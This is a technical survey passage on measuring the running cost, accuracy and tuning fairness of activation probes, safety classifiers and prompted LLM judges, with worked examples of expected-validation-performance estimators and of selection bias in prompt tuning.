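In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) measured how running many classifiers at once affects a server. Their classifiers use a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a long list of features, few of which are active on any one token. Each classifier combines about four of these features with simple logic, such as "feature A or feature B, but not feature C". The classifiers run inside vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, while the host generates text.

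They ran 1,000 classifiers of each type alongside Gemma-2-9B on one A100 graphics processor. The table gives the share of normal throughput that remained.

| Type of classifier | One layer, last token | All 42 layers, last token | All 42 layers, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, activations stored first | 98.5% | 92.3% | 85.1% |
| Linear, computed layer by layer | 98.1% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Small neural network | 96.8% | 84.9% | 81.3% |
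| Sparse-autoencoder probe | 95.8% | 84.8% | 66.1% |
| GateWatch | 97.6% | 97.5% | 97.1% |

A probe that reads one layer at the last token adds almost no overhead by this measure, whatever its type. Classifiers differ more when they read more of the model. Storing the activations of all 42 layers reduced throughput by 7.2% before any classifier had used them, and took 6.2% of the memory that the server needs for ongoing conversations. The linear classifiers recovered most of the lost throughput by updating their scores as each layer ran, so a probe's implementation can matter more than its formula.

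Throughput fell more than the FLOP count would suggest. A GateWatch classifier needs about 14,000 multiplications and as many additions per token. Running 1,000 classifiers takes about 0.15% of the computation Gemma-2-9B needs, but measured throughput fell by 2.4–2.9%, between 15 and 20 times as much. Delays grew more than throughput fell. At eight requests per second, the slowest 1% of waits between output tokens became 5.5% longer with GateWatch, 23.7% longer with the small neural networks and 95.5% longer with the sparse-autoencoder probes.

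Only 48 of the 1,000 GateWatch classifiers were real. The rest were synthetic copies with different features, and the rival classifiers that read all layers had random weights. This should not affect the timings, since multiplication takes the same time whatever the numbers are. However, the results come from only one model on one type of processor.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that a separate filter model adds an overhead of about 23%. They sampled 1,000 real exchanges, counted the tokens that each classifier would read and write, and applied the company's prices. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar figure of about 25% for using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen the inputs of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

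They then tested ways to avoid the separate model. They focused on user prompts, partly because a prompt classifier reads the same text as the host and can share its computation, and because input makes up most of the tokens. They trained all methods on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. They scored each method with a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives each tenfold range equal weight.

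The best method with a low running cost retrained only the host's last layer as a classifier and reused the layers below. It scored slightly higher than a separate model that had 25% of the host's running cost. A probe that kept a moving average of its token scores scored between separate models with 2% and 9% of the host's running cost. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt scored lower than the smallest separate model, which had 0.6% of the host's running cost, probably because a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average of a long text.

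Several of the costs in this comparison are illustrative, for commercial reasons. Cunningham and colleagues assign 4.25% to the retrained layer and 0.1% to the probes. The main result doesn't depend on the exact figures, since the retrained layer's running cost would have to be six times as high before it lost its advantage over the 25% model. However, the separate models might have scored better with longer training, which would not have raised their running cost. No one attacked the new classifiers directly, and a filter that works on old attacks may fail against people trying to defeat it.

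Separate filters can save time even when they don't save computation. A small model can process the prompt in parallel with the host model, so it doesn't have to delay the first word of the answer. Using a retrained last layer may cause a delay, because the host model first has to process an appended question.

A later Anthropic system shows how much a reported saving depends on the baseline. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a 40-fold reduction in compute from combining probes with other classifiers. Its baseline was a classifier that reads prompts and answers together and uses about 50% more compute than the previous generation. Measured against that earlier generation, the reduction is about 27-fold. An intermediate version without probes reduced compute by a factor of 5.4, but replacing the main classifier with an updated one accounted for a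 factor of 3. That part of the saving came from newer models and better engineering, which an operator could have adopted without changing the method.

### Reading a plot of accuracy against cost

A method can be ruled out if another is more accurate and uses fewer resources. The methods that remain form the Pareto front. Spanioli and David report the memory each classifier needs and its average accuracy over 24 tasks, such as recognising spam or sad tweets.

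| Classifier | Memory (KiB) | Accuracy | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GateWatch, up to 5 logic gates | 26.3 | 80.49% | yes |
| GateWatch, up to 10 logic gates | 38.0 | 80.77% | yes |
| Linear probe | 112.6 | 83.76% | yes |
| Small neural network | 254.0 | 83.82% | yes |
| Decision trees (XGBoost) | 314.3 | 82.11% | no |
| Sparse-autoencoder probe | 115,261 | 81.66% | no |

Spanioli and David emphasise that the smallest GateWatch classifiers come within 1.17 points of the sparse-autoencoder probe with 4,380 times less memory. But that probe is a weak baseline, because the linear probe beats it by 2.1 points with about a thousandth of the memory. GateWatch needs a quarter of the linear probe's memory and scores 3.3 points lower. GateWatch also reads every layer and token, while the other methods read only the last token at layer 20. When it is restricted to that token and layer, its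 accuracy is 74.02%. Small differences deserve caution, since the neural network is on the front by only 0.06 points.

Plots like this usually have a logarithmic cost axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios. On a linear axis, the first five methods in the table would all sit within the leftmost 0.3%. But a logarithmic axis also makes large increases look small, because the step from 1 to 10 units is as long as the step from 1 million to 10 million. A straight rising line means that every tenfold increase in cost adds the same number of points.

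Returns can diminish quickly, as they did with Oldfield and colleagues' probes. They start from a linear probe and add terms for interactions among up to five activations. By their formula, the full version has 257 times as many parameters as the linear probe. On Gemma-3-27B it raised F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, from 88.03% to 88.86%. Scores often did not rise steadily as they added terms, so a setting of the same method that uses more compute can fall below the front.

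A logarithmic axis has no zero, so a method that adds almost no compute needs an assumed position. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues placed their probes at 0.1% of the host's compute. Guan and colleagues' formula would put the rolling probe at 0.000016%, nearly four orders of magnitude lower. If the host's own computation is included, the rolling probe and the 4-billion-parameter monitor use 64 and 72 trillion FLOPs, so their points almost touch. Total compute is the better axis for deciding whether a monitor fits the compute budget, and marginal compute is better for deciding how many monitors to run.

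The front can also change with the unit of running cost. GateWatch is on the front when cost is measured in memory but not when it is measured in throughput, because 1,000 linear probes at layer 20 are more accurate and leave the server with 98.1% of its throughput, compared with 97.1% for GateWatch.

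## How is tuning effort made equal?

A detector uses compute every time it scores a text, but its builder does most of the tuning once, before the detector goes into service. Researchers can equalise tuning effort in four ways, and the choice can change which method ranks first. They can give every method the same number of trials, the same total compute for tuning or the same labelled data, or they can run every method with default settings.

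### One comparison under four rules

Suppose a team compares a probe with a classifier like the 2-billion-parameter one in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. Training that classifier took 80 GPU-hours over three runs, or about 27 GPU-hours each. Assume the team spends 3 GPU-hours running the host model over the training texts and storing the activations for the probe, and that each probe trial then takes one minute. The AUROC scores in this example are invented.

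| Rule | Probe | Classifier | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trials each | 0.88 after 3.3 hours | 0.92 after 540 hours | Classifier |
| 27 GPU-hours each | 0.89 after 1,440 trials | 0.85 after 1 trial | Probe |
| Default settings | 0.86 | 0.85 | Probe |
| 200 labelled texts each, trials unlimited | 0.84 | 0.78 | Probe |

The classifier wins only when each method gets the same number of trials, and it then uses about 160 times as much compute as the probe. Equal trials are suited to comparing how good each design is when properly tuned. A team with a fixed number of GPUs should care more about equal compute. Every rule also needs a cap on labels, which has to include the examples used to score the trials as well as those used for training. Shen and colleagues applied the label rule when they compared RoBERTa with Anchor.

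*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports a real comparison like this one, between three ways of representing words in a sentiment classifier. The first used fixed word vectors. The second used the activations of a language model called ELMo and left the model unchanged, as a probe does. The third fine-tuned ELMo. With less than 2 hours of training time, the fixed vectors gave the best expected result. Unchanged ELMo was best between about 6 hours and a day, and fine-tuned ELMo was best at larger budgets, such as 10 days. An earlier study had recommended leaving ELMo unchanged, but this experiment found that was best only for the middle budgets.

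The equal-trials rule is practical when models are small. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that training 36,000 language models of 12 to 142 million parameters took about 8,000 GPU-hours, or an average of 13 GPU-minutes each. At that rate, a 30-trial search takes less than 7 GPU-hours, while the same search for the 2-billion-parameter detector would take 800 GPU-hours.

Researchers with a large model tend to run few trials, while those with a probe can run many. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) tried about 100 configurations per dataset for probes that classify toxic messages and other texts. They note that a search this large would be prohibitive for separate monitors with billions of parameters. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, their best probe on a 3-billion-parameter host had an F1 of 84.5%. A separate 780-million-parameter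 classifier had 82.2%, but they took that score from an earlier publication and did not retune the classifier. If F1 were normally distributed across configurations with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 100 would average about 2.5 points above the mean, enough to account for the probe's 2.3-point lead.

### What one trial is worth

Equal trial counts can still mean unequal tuning. *A Systematic Evaluation Protocol of Graph-Derived Signals for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) allows 50 trials for every classifier. A linear support vector machine has a single setting to tune, so 50 trials cover its range densely. A small neural network has six settings. Four of those are chosen from lists of options, which give 84 possible combinations, so 50 trials can't cover every combination even once, let alone with different learning rates.

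The search method also affects tuning results. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) compares a language model that proposed settings with TPE, a standard algorithm that uses earlier results to choose the next trial. Both tuned the same training task from the same starting configuration. The language model reached a loss of 0.9780 at its tenth trial, while TPE's best in 30 trials was 0.9808 (lower is better). The comparison covers only one task, and a trial count leaves out the compute the language model used to propose settings. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) adds another reason for caution, because it attributes a language model's head start to a default configuration rather than the model's skill.

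Counting trials avoids some problems with clock time. *Accuracy Can Lie* (2025), a study of software configuration, counts them partly because running times vary with the machine's other work. Only new configurations count towards its budget. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) instead enforces a time budget, including 300 seconds for the final training of each model. A time limit reflects how much time users have, but slow methods then complete fewer trials. *TabBioMed* (2026) compares caps of 25, 50, 100 and 200 configurations. If a search ends before reaching its cap, the study uses only the trials that fit the budget. A tester who limits both trials and time should report how many trials each method completed.

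### Expected validation performance

A tester doesn't have to choose a single budget in advance. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues proposed plotting each method's expected validation performance against n, the number of random trials in a search. Expected validation performance is the average best validation score that a search of n trials would reach. The plot needs no experiments beyond the search.

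Suppose a builder has run B random trials and sorted their validation scores from lowest, s₁, to highest, s_B. To estimate the best score from a search of n trials, the builder imagines drawing n scores at random from these B, with replacement.

A single draw is no higher than sᵢ with probability i/B, because i of the B scores are that low. The draws are independent, so all n of them are no higher than sᵢ with probability (i/B)ⁿ. The best draw equals sᵢ if all n draws are no higher than sᵢ but at least one is higher than sᵢ₋₁. Subtracting gives the probability of that: (i/B)ⁿ − ((i−1)/B)ⁿ. The expected best score is each score times its probability, added up:

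EVP(n) = Σ sᵢ × [ (i/B)ⁿ − ((i−1)/B)ⁿ ], for i from 1 to B

Take two detectors with five trials each. Detector A scored 0.80, 0.82, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.90, and detector B scored 0.86, 0.86, 0.87, 0.87 and 0.87. For n = 2, the five weights are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25. Detector A's expected best score is therefore

(0.80 × 1 + 0.82 × 3 + 0.84 × 5 + 0.86 × 7 + 0.90 × 9) / 25 = 0.863

and the same weights give 0.868 for detector B.

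| Trials (n) | Detector A | Detector B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.844 | 0.866 | B |
| 2 | 0.863 | 0.868 | B |
| 3 | 0.874 | 0.869 | A |
| 4 | 0.880 | 0.870 | A |
| 5 | 0.885 | 0.870 | A |

B is the better choice for someone who plans to run one or two trials, and A is better for three or more. Reporting only the best scores, 0.90 for A and 0.87 for B, would not show this. The estimate for A at five trials is below 0.90 because, about a third of the time, five new draws would not include that score.

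Dodge and colleagues found such a crossing when they compared two classifiers on film-review sentences. They ran 50 random trials of logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) and 50 of a convolutional neural network. Expected accuracy was higher for logistic regression with fewer than 10 trials and for the neural network with more.

### When one method's trials cost more

Now suppose that a trial of detector A uses 10 units of compute and a trial of B uses 1. A can't run with fewer than 10 units. Its expected score is 0.844 at 10 units, 0.863 at 20 and 0.874 at 30. B reaches 0.870 with 5 units, so A overtakes B at a budget of 30 units instead of at the third trial.

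Even there, A's lead is provisional. A budget of 30 units allows 30 trials of B, but B's builder has run only five. The formula's estimate cannot exceed the best score recorded so far, so it cannot account for a higher score in the other 25 trials. The tester should run them before declaring A the winner.

Navon and Bronstein (2022), in *Random Search Hyper-Parameter Tuning*, estimated how much one more random trial is worth. For a sixth trial, their formula gives an expected gain of 0.0034 for detector A and 0.00006 for B. Detector A gains more even per unit of compute, since its trials use only ten times as much. But the formula also assumes that the new trial won't beat the current record, and the chance of beating it is the main reason to run the trial. They proved that the error in the estimate is at most 6√(log k / k) after k trials. This limit is 3.4 for five trials, on a score that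 runs from 0 to 1, and it falls below 1 only after about 190 trials. The formula is therefore a rough guide to when to stop, with no useful guarantee at normal budgets.

### Three estimators

With only five scores, the answer depends on how the repeated search is modelled. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compares three estimators. V, the one above, puts each score back after drawing it. U, from a 2020 paper by Tang and colleagues, doesn't, so no recorded trial can come up twice. W allows repeats but counts each combination of scores once, whatever their order. For example, V gives a draw of 0.80 and 0.90 twice the weight of a draw of 0.80 twice, because the mixed pair can occur in two orders. W weights the two draws equally, so it gives more weight to low scores than V does.

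| Estimator | A at n = 3 | B at n = 3 | A at n = 5 | B at n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.8820 | 0.8700 | 0.9000 | 0.8700 |
| V | 0.8738 | 0.8694 | 0.8851 | 0.8699 |
| W | 0.8686 | 0.8689 | 0.8778 | 0.8695 |

Detector A leads at three trials under U and V, but B is still just ahead under W.

U is unbiased, meaning that if many teams repeated the whole experiment, their U estimates would average out to the true value. V and W are too low on average, W more so. But U also has the highest variance, so the teams' U estimates would vary more than their V or W estimates. Dodge and colleagues simulated searches of 30 trials and found that V had the smallest mean squared error, which combines bias and variance.

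They also tested how often each estimator picks the wrong model. After 100 trials each, a convolutional network had a higher expected best score than a linear classifier at every budget. They then repeatedly drew 15 to 30 of those trials and checked which model each estimator ranked higher. U was wrong more often than V or W. This is a concern for ordinary practice because when n equals the number of trials run, U is the highest score, which is what most publications report.

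Dodge and colleagues recommend V, but they tested for wrong conclusions on only one pair of models, and V's bias differs between methods. At five trials, V is 0.015 below U for detector A but only 0.0001 below it for detector B, so V favours methods whose scores vary little. When two curves are close, running more trials is safer than relying on a particular estimator. With 100 trials, the three estimators gave nearly the same curves.

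### Why the formula needs random search

All three estimators assume that the trials are independent draws from one distribution. Random search meets this assumption because it picks each configuration without using earlier results. TPE violates it, as does a person who adjusts the settings by hand after each run. The last trials of a 30-trial adaptive search are usually good because they build on the first ones. If a tester uses all 30 scores to estimate the result of a five-trial search, the estimate will include scores from configurations that a five-trial search would probably never have reached.

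The tester can instead repeat the whole adaptive search several times, or simulate it. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran all 60 configurations of its method for training agents to reach goals, then simulated an adaptive search over the recorded results. The expected success rate was 65% after one evaluation, 80% after 35 and 84% after 200. The best of three tuned rivals reached 53%, so the size of the search does not explain the method's lead on this task. The choice of the 60 configurations might have helped, though.

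Random search also lets a tester use the same trials for several metrics. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) trained 30 random configurations once and picked the best one separately for each metric. An adaptive search for the highest AUROC would have to be run again for the highest TPR at 1% FPR.

Rankings can take more tuning trials to stabilise than scores do. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) used 200 trials for every combination of algorithm and dataset on robot-control and similar tasks. Smaller searches often found strong configurations before they reproduced the full search's ranking. The study recommends 25–50 trials as a compromise.

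### Effort that a trial count leaves out

Someone has to choose the range of values before a search starts. If one team knows from experience which learning rates work and another has to search across five orders of magnitude, ten trials help the first team more.

*Training neural networks faster with minimal tuning using pre-computed lists of hyperparameters* (2025) measures this advantage. It compiles a list of five configurations from results on earlier training tasks, then tests the list on a task left out of those results. On most tasks, these five trials did as well as at least 15 random trials from a broad range. On two of the eight tasks, the list was no better than five random trials. Giving two methods five trials each could therefore hide at least a threefold difference in tuning effort on most tasks.

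Inherited settings may give little advantage. *Default Machine Learning Hyperparameters Do Not Provide Informative Initialization for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) reports that searches starting near a library's default settings did not significantly outperform searches starting at random. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't prove the benefit is zero, and general-purpose defaults carry less information than a list compiled from similar tasks. The search-space objection therefore has to be checked case by case. Testers can publish each range and its source, and rerun the search with equally broad ranges to see whether the ranking changes.

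Each design option tried also counts as a trial. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tuned a probe on Llama-3.3-70B. It first compared layers using logistic regression on averaged activations, then tried every combination of three probe types and three ways of choosing tokens at each of the five best layers. If the first step covered all 80 layers, the paper compared 120 different probes. The best was logistic regression on averaged activations, so a reader who saw only the final design might think it had needed no search.

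Architecture can affect results more than the usual settings do. In Meyoyan and Del Corro's study, replacing simple pooling with an attention mechanism raised F1 on ToxicChat from 73.5% to 84.5%. This 11-point gain was nearly five times the probe's lead over the separate classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) includes a probe named after AlphaEvolve, Google's automated system for searching over programs. An automated search can evaluate many designs, and each design it scores on validation data is a trial.

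Random seeds count towards the tuning budget if the builder selects among them. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) treats the seed as one more parameter to tune, so a detector with ten candidate seeds gets ten trials without any change to its design. Running ten seeds and reporting their average gives the method no advantage, because it only measures how much the result varies.

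Human labour is harder to count. Baidya and colleagues used one training recipe for their five text classifiers, but DeBERTa-v3 failed numerically at the reduced precision the others used, so they trained it at full precision. They also had to turn off the reloading of saved models, because the saved and reloaded parameters had inconsistent names. Diagnosing these problems took work that neither a trial count nor a total of GPU-hours includes, and a less patient team might have reported that DeBERTa-v3 was a poor detector.

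Researchers can cap an AI agent's tuning effort by limiting its time and compute. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 twelve hours and eight GPUs to improve published scientific models. In a separate experiment with the same resources, the agent may search over existing settings but not change the model's structure. Comparing the two experiments separates the benefit of a new design from the benefit of tuning. The baselines still differ in how much they were tuned beforehand, because only ten of the 20 came with tuned settings from their original papers.

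### If users run the defaults

Many users install a detector and never tune it. A comparison of tuned methods measures configurations they won't use, and the method that ranks first after equal tuning could do badly with its default settings. Benchmarks can address this by reporting both default and tuned scores.

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared 16 methods in *TabArena*, a benchmark of 51 datasets of tables, such as customer or medical records. To equalise tuning effort, they ran one default configuration and 200 random configurations of every method that has settings to tune. They report the default score, the score of the best configuration, and the score of an ensemble that combines several configurations of one method. CatBoost, which builds decision trees, ranked first after tuning without ensembling. With ensembling, two neural networks, TabM and RealMLP, and another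 tree method, LightGBM, moved ahead of it. Ensembles take more compute to run, so a user with little compute might still prefer CatBoost.

Two pretrained models, TabICL and TabDPT, were exceptions to the protocol and ran only with defaults because their original papers specify no search. Erickson and colleagues developed many of the search ranges with the methods' authors, which helps those methods perform well but gives them the benefit of their authors' experience. They also acknowledge that they can't tell from one fixed set of 200 configurations how much the results would change with a different random set.

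Tuning can make a detector worse. In *Memory-Based Malware Detection under Limited Data Conditions* (2026), tuning improved scores by about 2–4% on average, but XGBoost, another tree method, did better with its defaults. The paper's suggested reasons include a small dataset and a search too short for the number of settings. Including the default among the trials, as Erickson and colleagues did, at least ensures that the chosen configuration does no worse than the default on validation data.

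A default score can also be ambiguous, because some methods lack a complete set of defaults. Quaremba and colleagues set the strength of their probe's penalty on large weights to 1, the usual library setting. But no library has a default layer for reading a language model's activations, and in their better probe they avoided choosing one by averaging over all layers.

### One protocol for 113 tasks

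*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark closer to the detectors considered here. It tested whether probes work better when they read a sparse autoencoder's features instead of raw activations. The 113 tasks ranged from recognising front-page headlines to checking whether one sentence follows from another. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B, with up to 1,024 training examples per task.

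The study tested five kinds of classifier on raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on compressed activations, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a small neural network. It tried ten hyperparameter settings for each and kept the one with the highest validation AUROC. The probes on autoencoder features used only logistic regression.

Kantamneni and colleagues then compared two toolkits, one with only the five baselines and one that also included the autoencoder probes. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score from each toolkit and measured it on test data. Choosing by validation score prevents a researcher from crediting a new method with every task where it happens to have the highest test score. They chose an autoencoder probe from the larger toolkit on 14 of the 113 tasks, but that toolkit's average test score was slightly lower than the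 baseline toolkit's. Autoencoder probes also brought no average improvement when there were fewer training examples or one class was rare.

Ten configurations covered some methods better than others. Logistic regression has one hyperparameter to tune, so ten values cover it well, but the decision trees have eight. Kantamneni and colleagues also read activations from layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which may have hurt the autoencoder probes. But they used test scores to decide which autoencoders to include, which should have helped those probes. The autoencoder probes still added nothing on average, so weak tuning on their side is unlikely to explain the result, at least at that layer.

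The researchers had to change the protocol when the validation data no longer resembled the test data. In one experiment, they deliberately mislabelled some of the training and validation examples. In another, they tested the probes on altered texts, including translations. Choosing a method by its validation score made little sense in either case, so they compared logistic regression directly with a single autoencoder probe. Logistic regression did better on average in both experiments.

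## What does tuning a judge's prompt do to a comparison?

A prompted judge has no weights to train, but its builder still has to choose a model, write the instructions, decide whether to include worked examples and set the answer format. Each combination the builder tries counts as a tuning trial. McKenzie and colleagues tried four prompts per model, and automated searches try many more. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop et al., 2026) describes one such search, HPSS, which divides a judge's prompt into parts such as the evaluation criteria, the scoring scale and the order of the components, and runs a genetic search over them. Two judges can therefore use the same model and the same compute per item but have had very different tuning budgets.

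### A search over 4,480 judges

Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, tuned judges that compare two chatbots' answers to the same instruction. They measured how often a judge made the same choice as a person, who could prefer either answer or call a tie, so random guessing would match the person 33% of the time.

Their prompts used one of five output formats:

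- a letter for the better answer
- a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better"
- a score from 0 to 10 for each answer
- one number between 0 and 1
- an average of scores on five criteria, such as clarity and conciseness.

The prompt could also include a worked example, ask the judge to answer the instruction itself first, ask for an explanation, and require JSON output. Each of these four options was either on or off, which makes 5 × 2⁴ = 80 prompts. Salinas and colleagues combined each prompt with seven open-weight models, four temperatures (which control how random the output is) and a choice between judging the answers in one order or averaging over both. This gave 80 × 7 × 4 × 2 = 4,480 judges.

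Running every judge on the full validation set of 3,548 comparisons would have taken 15.9 million judgements. Salinas and colleagues instead ran every judge on 400 comparisons, the best 1,200 judges on 1,200 comparisons, and the best 400 on the full set. This took 4.65 million judgements, about 29% as many. However, a good judge could do badly on the first 400 comparisons by chance and be dropped.

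The best judges were chosen on accuracy and cost together. At each stage, the judges on the Pareto front ranked first, the front among the remaining judges ranked second, and so on until all were ranked. A small model with a good prompt could therefore be kept alongside a large model that was more accurate.

The search cost about $2,100. The thousandfold saving in the title comes from a comparison with the method of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses a judge to rank chatbots. That method tests a judge by having it rate 20 chatbots on 500 instructions and comparing the resulting ranking with a human one. At the published GPT-4 price of 5 cents per judgement, testing 4,480 judges this way would cost $2.24 million. The open models in the search averaged about 0.05 cents per judgement, so with them the Arena-Hard method would cost about $21,000. The search design therefore saves about tenfold,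 and the other factor of a hundred comes from using less expensive models.

Agreement with people is also a less noisy measure than agreement between rankings. With 6,500 judgements, it was precise enough to distinguish a 32-billion-parameter judge from a 72-billion-parameter one (48% against 50%, each with a standard deviation of 0.6 points). Their rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.88 were too close to distinguish them, given standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.07.

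### Which choices mattered

Salinas and colleagues counted how often each setting appeared among the 100 judges with the highest agreement on the first 400 comparisons. The choice of model mattered most, and larger models generally did better. The output format mattered almost as much, and asking for a separate score for each answer worked best. Averaging over both orders of the answers helped, higher temperatures hurt, and using JSON made little difference. Including a worked example helped large models but made small ones worse.

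Asking the judge for an explanation, or for its own answer first, lowered agreement. This is surprising because written reasoning often helps language models. All seven models predate the widespread use of models trained to reason at length, and Salinas and colleagues caution that the finding may not apply to such models.

Prompts that worked well for one small model tended to work for other small models, and the same was true among large models, but different prompts suited the two groups. A tester who tunes a prompt on a large judge and reuses it for a small one therefore puts the small judge at a disadvantage.

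Salinas and colleagues then took the most accurate judge in each of three size classes and scored it on test data not used in the search. Their validation data also came from LMSys, a collection of human preferences. PandaLM and JudgeLM are judges that other researchers fine-tuned on preference data.

| Judge | Agreement on LMSys | Agreement on PandaLM's test set | Cost per 1,000 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
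| Always prefer the longer answer | 42% | 60% | none |
| PandaLM, 7 billion parameters | 38% | 62% | $6.00 |
| JudgeLM, 7 billion parameters | 42% | not reported | $8.60 |
| Arena-Hard's prompt on GPT-4o mini | 50% | not reported | $1.20 |
| Tuned, under 10 billion parameters | 45% | 67% | $0.21 |
| Tuned, up to 32 billion | 47% | 78% | $0.48 |
| Tuned, up to 72 billion | 49% | 76% | $0.48 |

The LMSys column favours the tuned judges over the two fine-tuned ones, because the search used 3,548 labelled comparisons from LMSys, while the fine-tuned judges were trained on other data. PandaLM's own test set reverses this advantage, but the tuned judges still scored higher there. The smallest of them scored 67%, the same as the 70-billion-parameter version of PandaLM.

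The table doesn't show how much the tuning added, because it has no row for the same models with an ordinary prompt. In a separate experiment, Qwen2.5 judges with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters and a default prompt agreed with people on 45%, 48% and 50% of LMSys comparisons. The samples may differ in difficulty, but these figures are so close to those of the tuned judges that the default prompt was probably already good. Scores varied widely among the 80 prompts for any one model, so a careless choice could still have lowered a judge's score by many points.

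### How picking the best prompt inflates its score

Salinas and colleagues avoided selection bias by using separate test data. Selection bias is the upward error that comes from reporting the highest of several scores. Suppose a builder writes ten prompts that all have a true accuracy of 80% and scores each on 100 validation items. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best score will average 86%, so a builder who reports it will overstate the judge's accuracy by 6 points on average.

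| Prompts tried | Average best score on 100 items | True accuracy of the chosen prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80% |
| 5 | 84.6% | 80% |
| 10 | 86.0% | 80% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 80% |

A rival with the same accuracy and a single prompt would appear to be 6 points worse than the judge with ten.

The errors of real prompts are not independent, because every prompt is scored on the same items. If the 100 items are easy, all ten scores rise together, which doesn't affect which prompt the builder chooses. Only errors that differ between prompts affect the choice, so if half of the error variance is common to all ten, the inflation falls from 6 points to a little over 4. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) found a common share between 40% and 56% when they measured how much rewritten prompts improved on the prompt they would replace.

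In one experiment, Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite whenever it scored higher. The tasks were sorting questions by type and solving mathematical word problems, not judging, but tuning a judge's prompt involves the same selection step. With 16 items for choosing between prompts, the final prompt's score on those items was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. With 16 validation items, the measured gains from two widely used prompt optimisers were also too high, by 26 points for GEPA and 7 for MIPROv2.

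Published scores may also reflect prompt selection. *One prompt is not enough* (2026), a study of prompts for embedding models, reran models with a range of plausible instructions and found that most developers had reported scores above the median across those instructions. The paper calls this "prompt hacking" but notes that it need not be deliberate, since a developer may just report the prompt that worked best during development.

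### Tuned against default prompts on eleven models

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, asked whether this bias can change a decision about which prompt to use. They tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The two tuners were random search and DSPy, a programming framework whose optimiser writes candidate instructions and selects worked examples. Each tuning run used 100 questions and a budget of 500,000, 1.5 million, 3 million or 6.5 million tokens, and produced a shortlist of six or ten prompts. There were 176 combinations of subject, tuner, model and budget.

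For each combination, Xu and colleagues used more than a thousand further questions to estimate the tuned score and compared it with the score of the default prompt. They tested four ways of reporting the tuned score:

- **Best score.** Score the whole shortlist on all the questions and report the highest result.
- **One split.** Choose the best prompt on one part of the questions and report its score on the rest.
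- **Ten splits.** Repeat this with ten random splits and average the results.
- **SIREN.** This is their proposed correction. It also uses ten random splits, but one half of the questions sets a weight for each prompt, with more weight for higher scores, and the other half supplies the scores for a weighted average.

SIREN also gives a confidence interval. Without rerunning the tuner, it randomly reweights the questions many times and measures how much the estimate moves, including movement caused by changes in the prompts' weights.

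The table counts how often each method was wrong about whether tuning had raised or lowered the score.

| Reporting method | Maths, random search (of 44) | Maths, DSPy (of 44) | Law, random search (of 44) | Law, DSPy (of 44) | Total (of 176) | Total against the method's own target (of 176) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 23 | 11 | 29 | 4 | 67 | 11 |
| One split | 9 | 13 | 24 | 9 | 55 | 50 |
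| Ten splits | 15 | 5 | 17 | 4 | 41 | 28 |
| SIREN | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 11 |

A larger tuning budget did not fix the errors. With DSPy on mathematics, the best-score method was wrong for two of the eleven models at the smallest budget and for three at each larger budget.

The first five columns of results measure every method against SIREN's own target, the expected result of picking a prompt at random according to SIREN's weights. This makes SIREN look far better than reporting the best score. The weights are nearly equal. With the setting that Xu and colleagues used, if one prompt has 35% accuracy and another has 25%, the better one gets 52.5% of the weight they share. The target is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist, including its bad prompts. For one Qwen model on mathematics, the target was 21.3%, while the best prompt scored 32.4% and selection over ten splits gave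 32.3% on questions not used to make the choice. Most of that 11-point gap is a real difference between a good prompt and an average one.

The last column shows how accurately each method estimates the result that its own way of choosing would give on fresh data. Reporting the best score and SIREN are about equally accurate: each gets the direction wrong 11 times, and their average errors are 0.22 and 0.24 points. Selection bias was small because there were many questions and the lists were short. A builder who plans to deploy the best prompt would learn little from SIREN at this setting, although putting more weight on the highest scores would bring SIREN's target closer to the deployed prompt.

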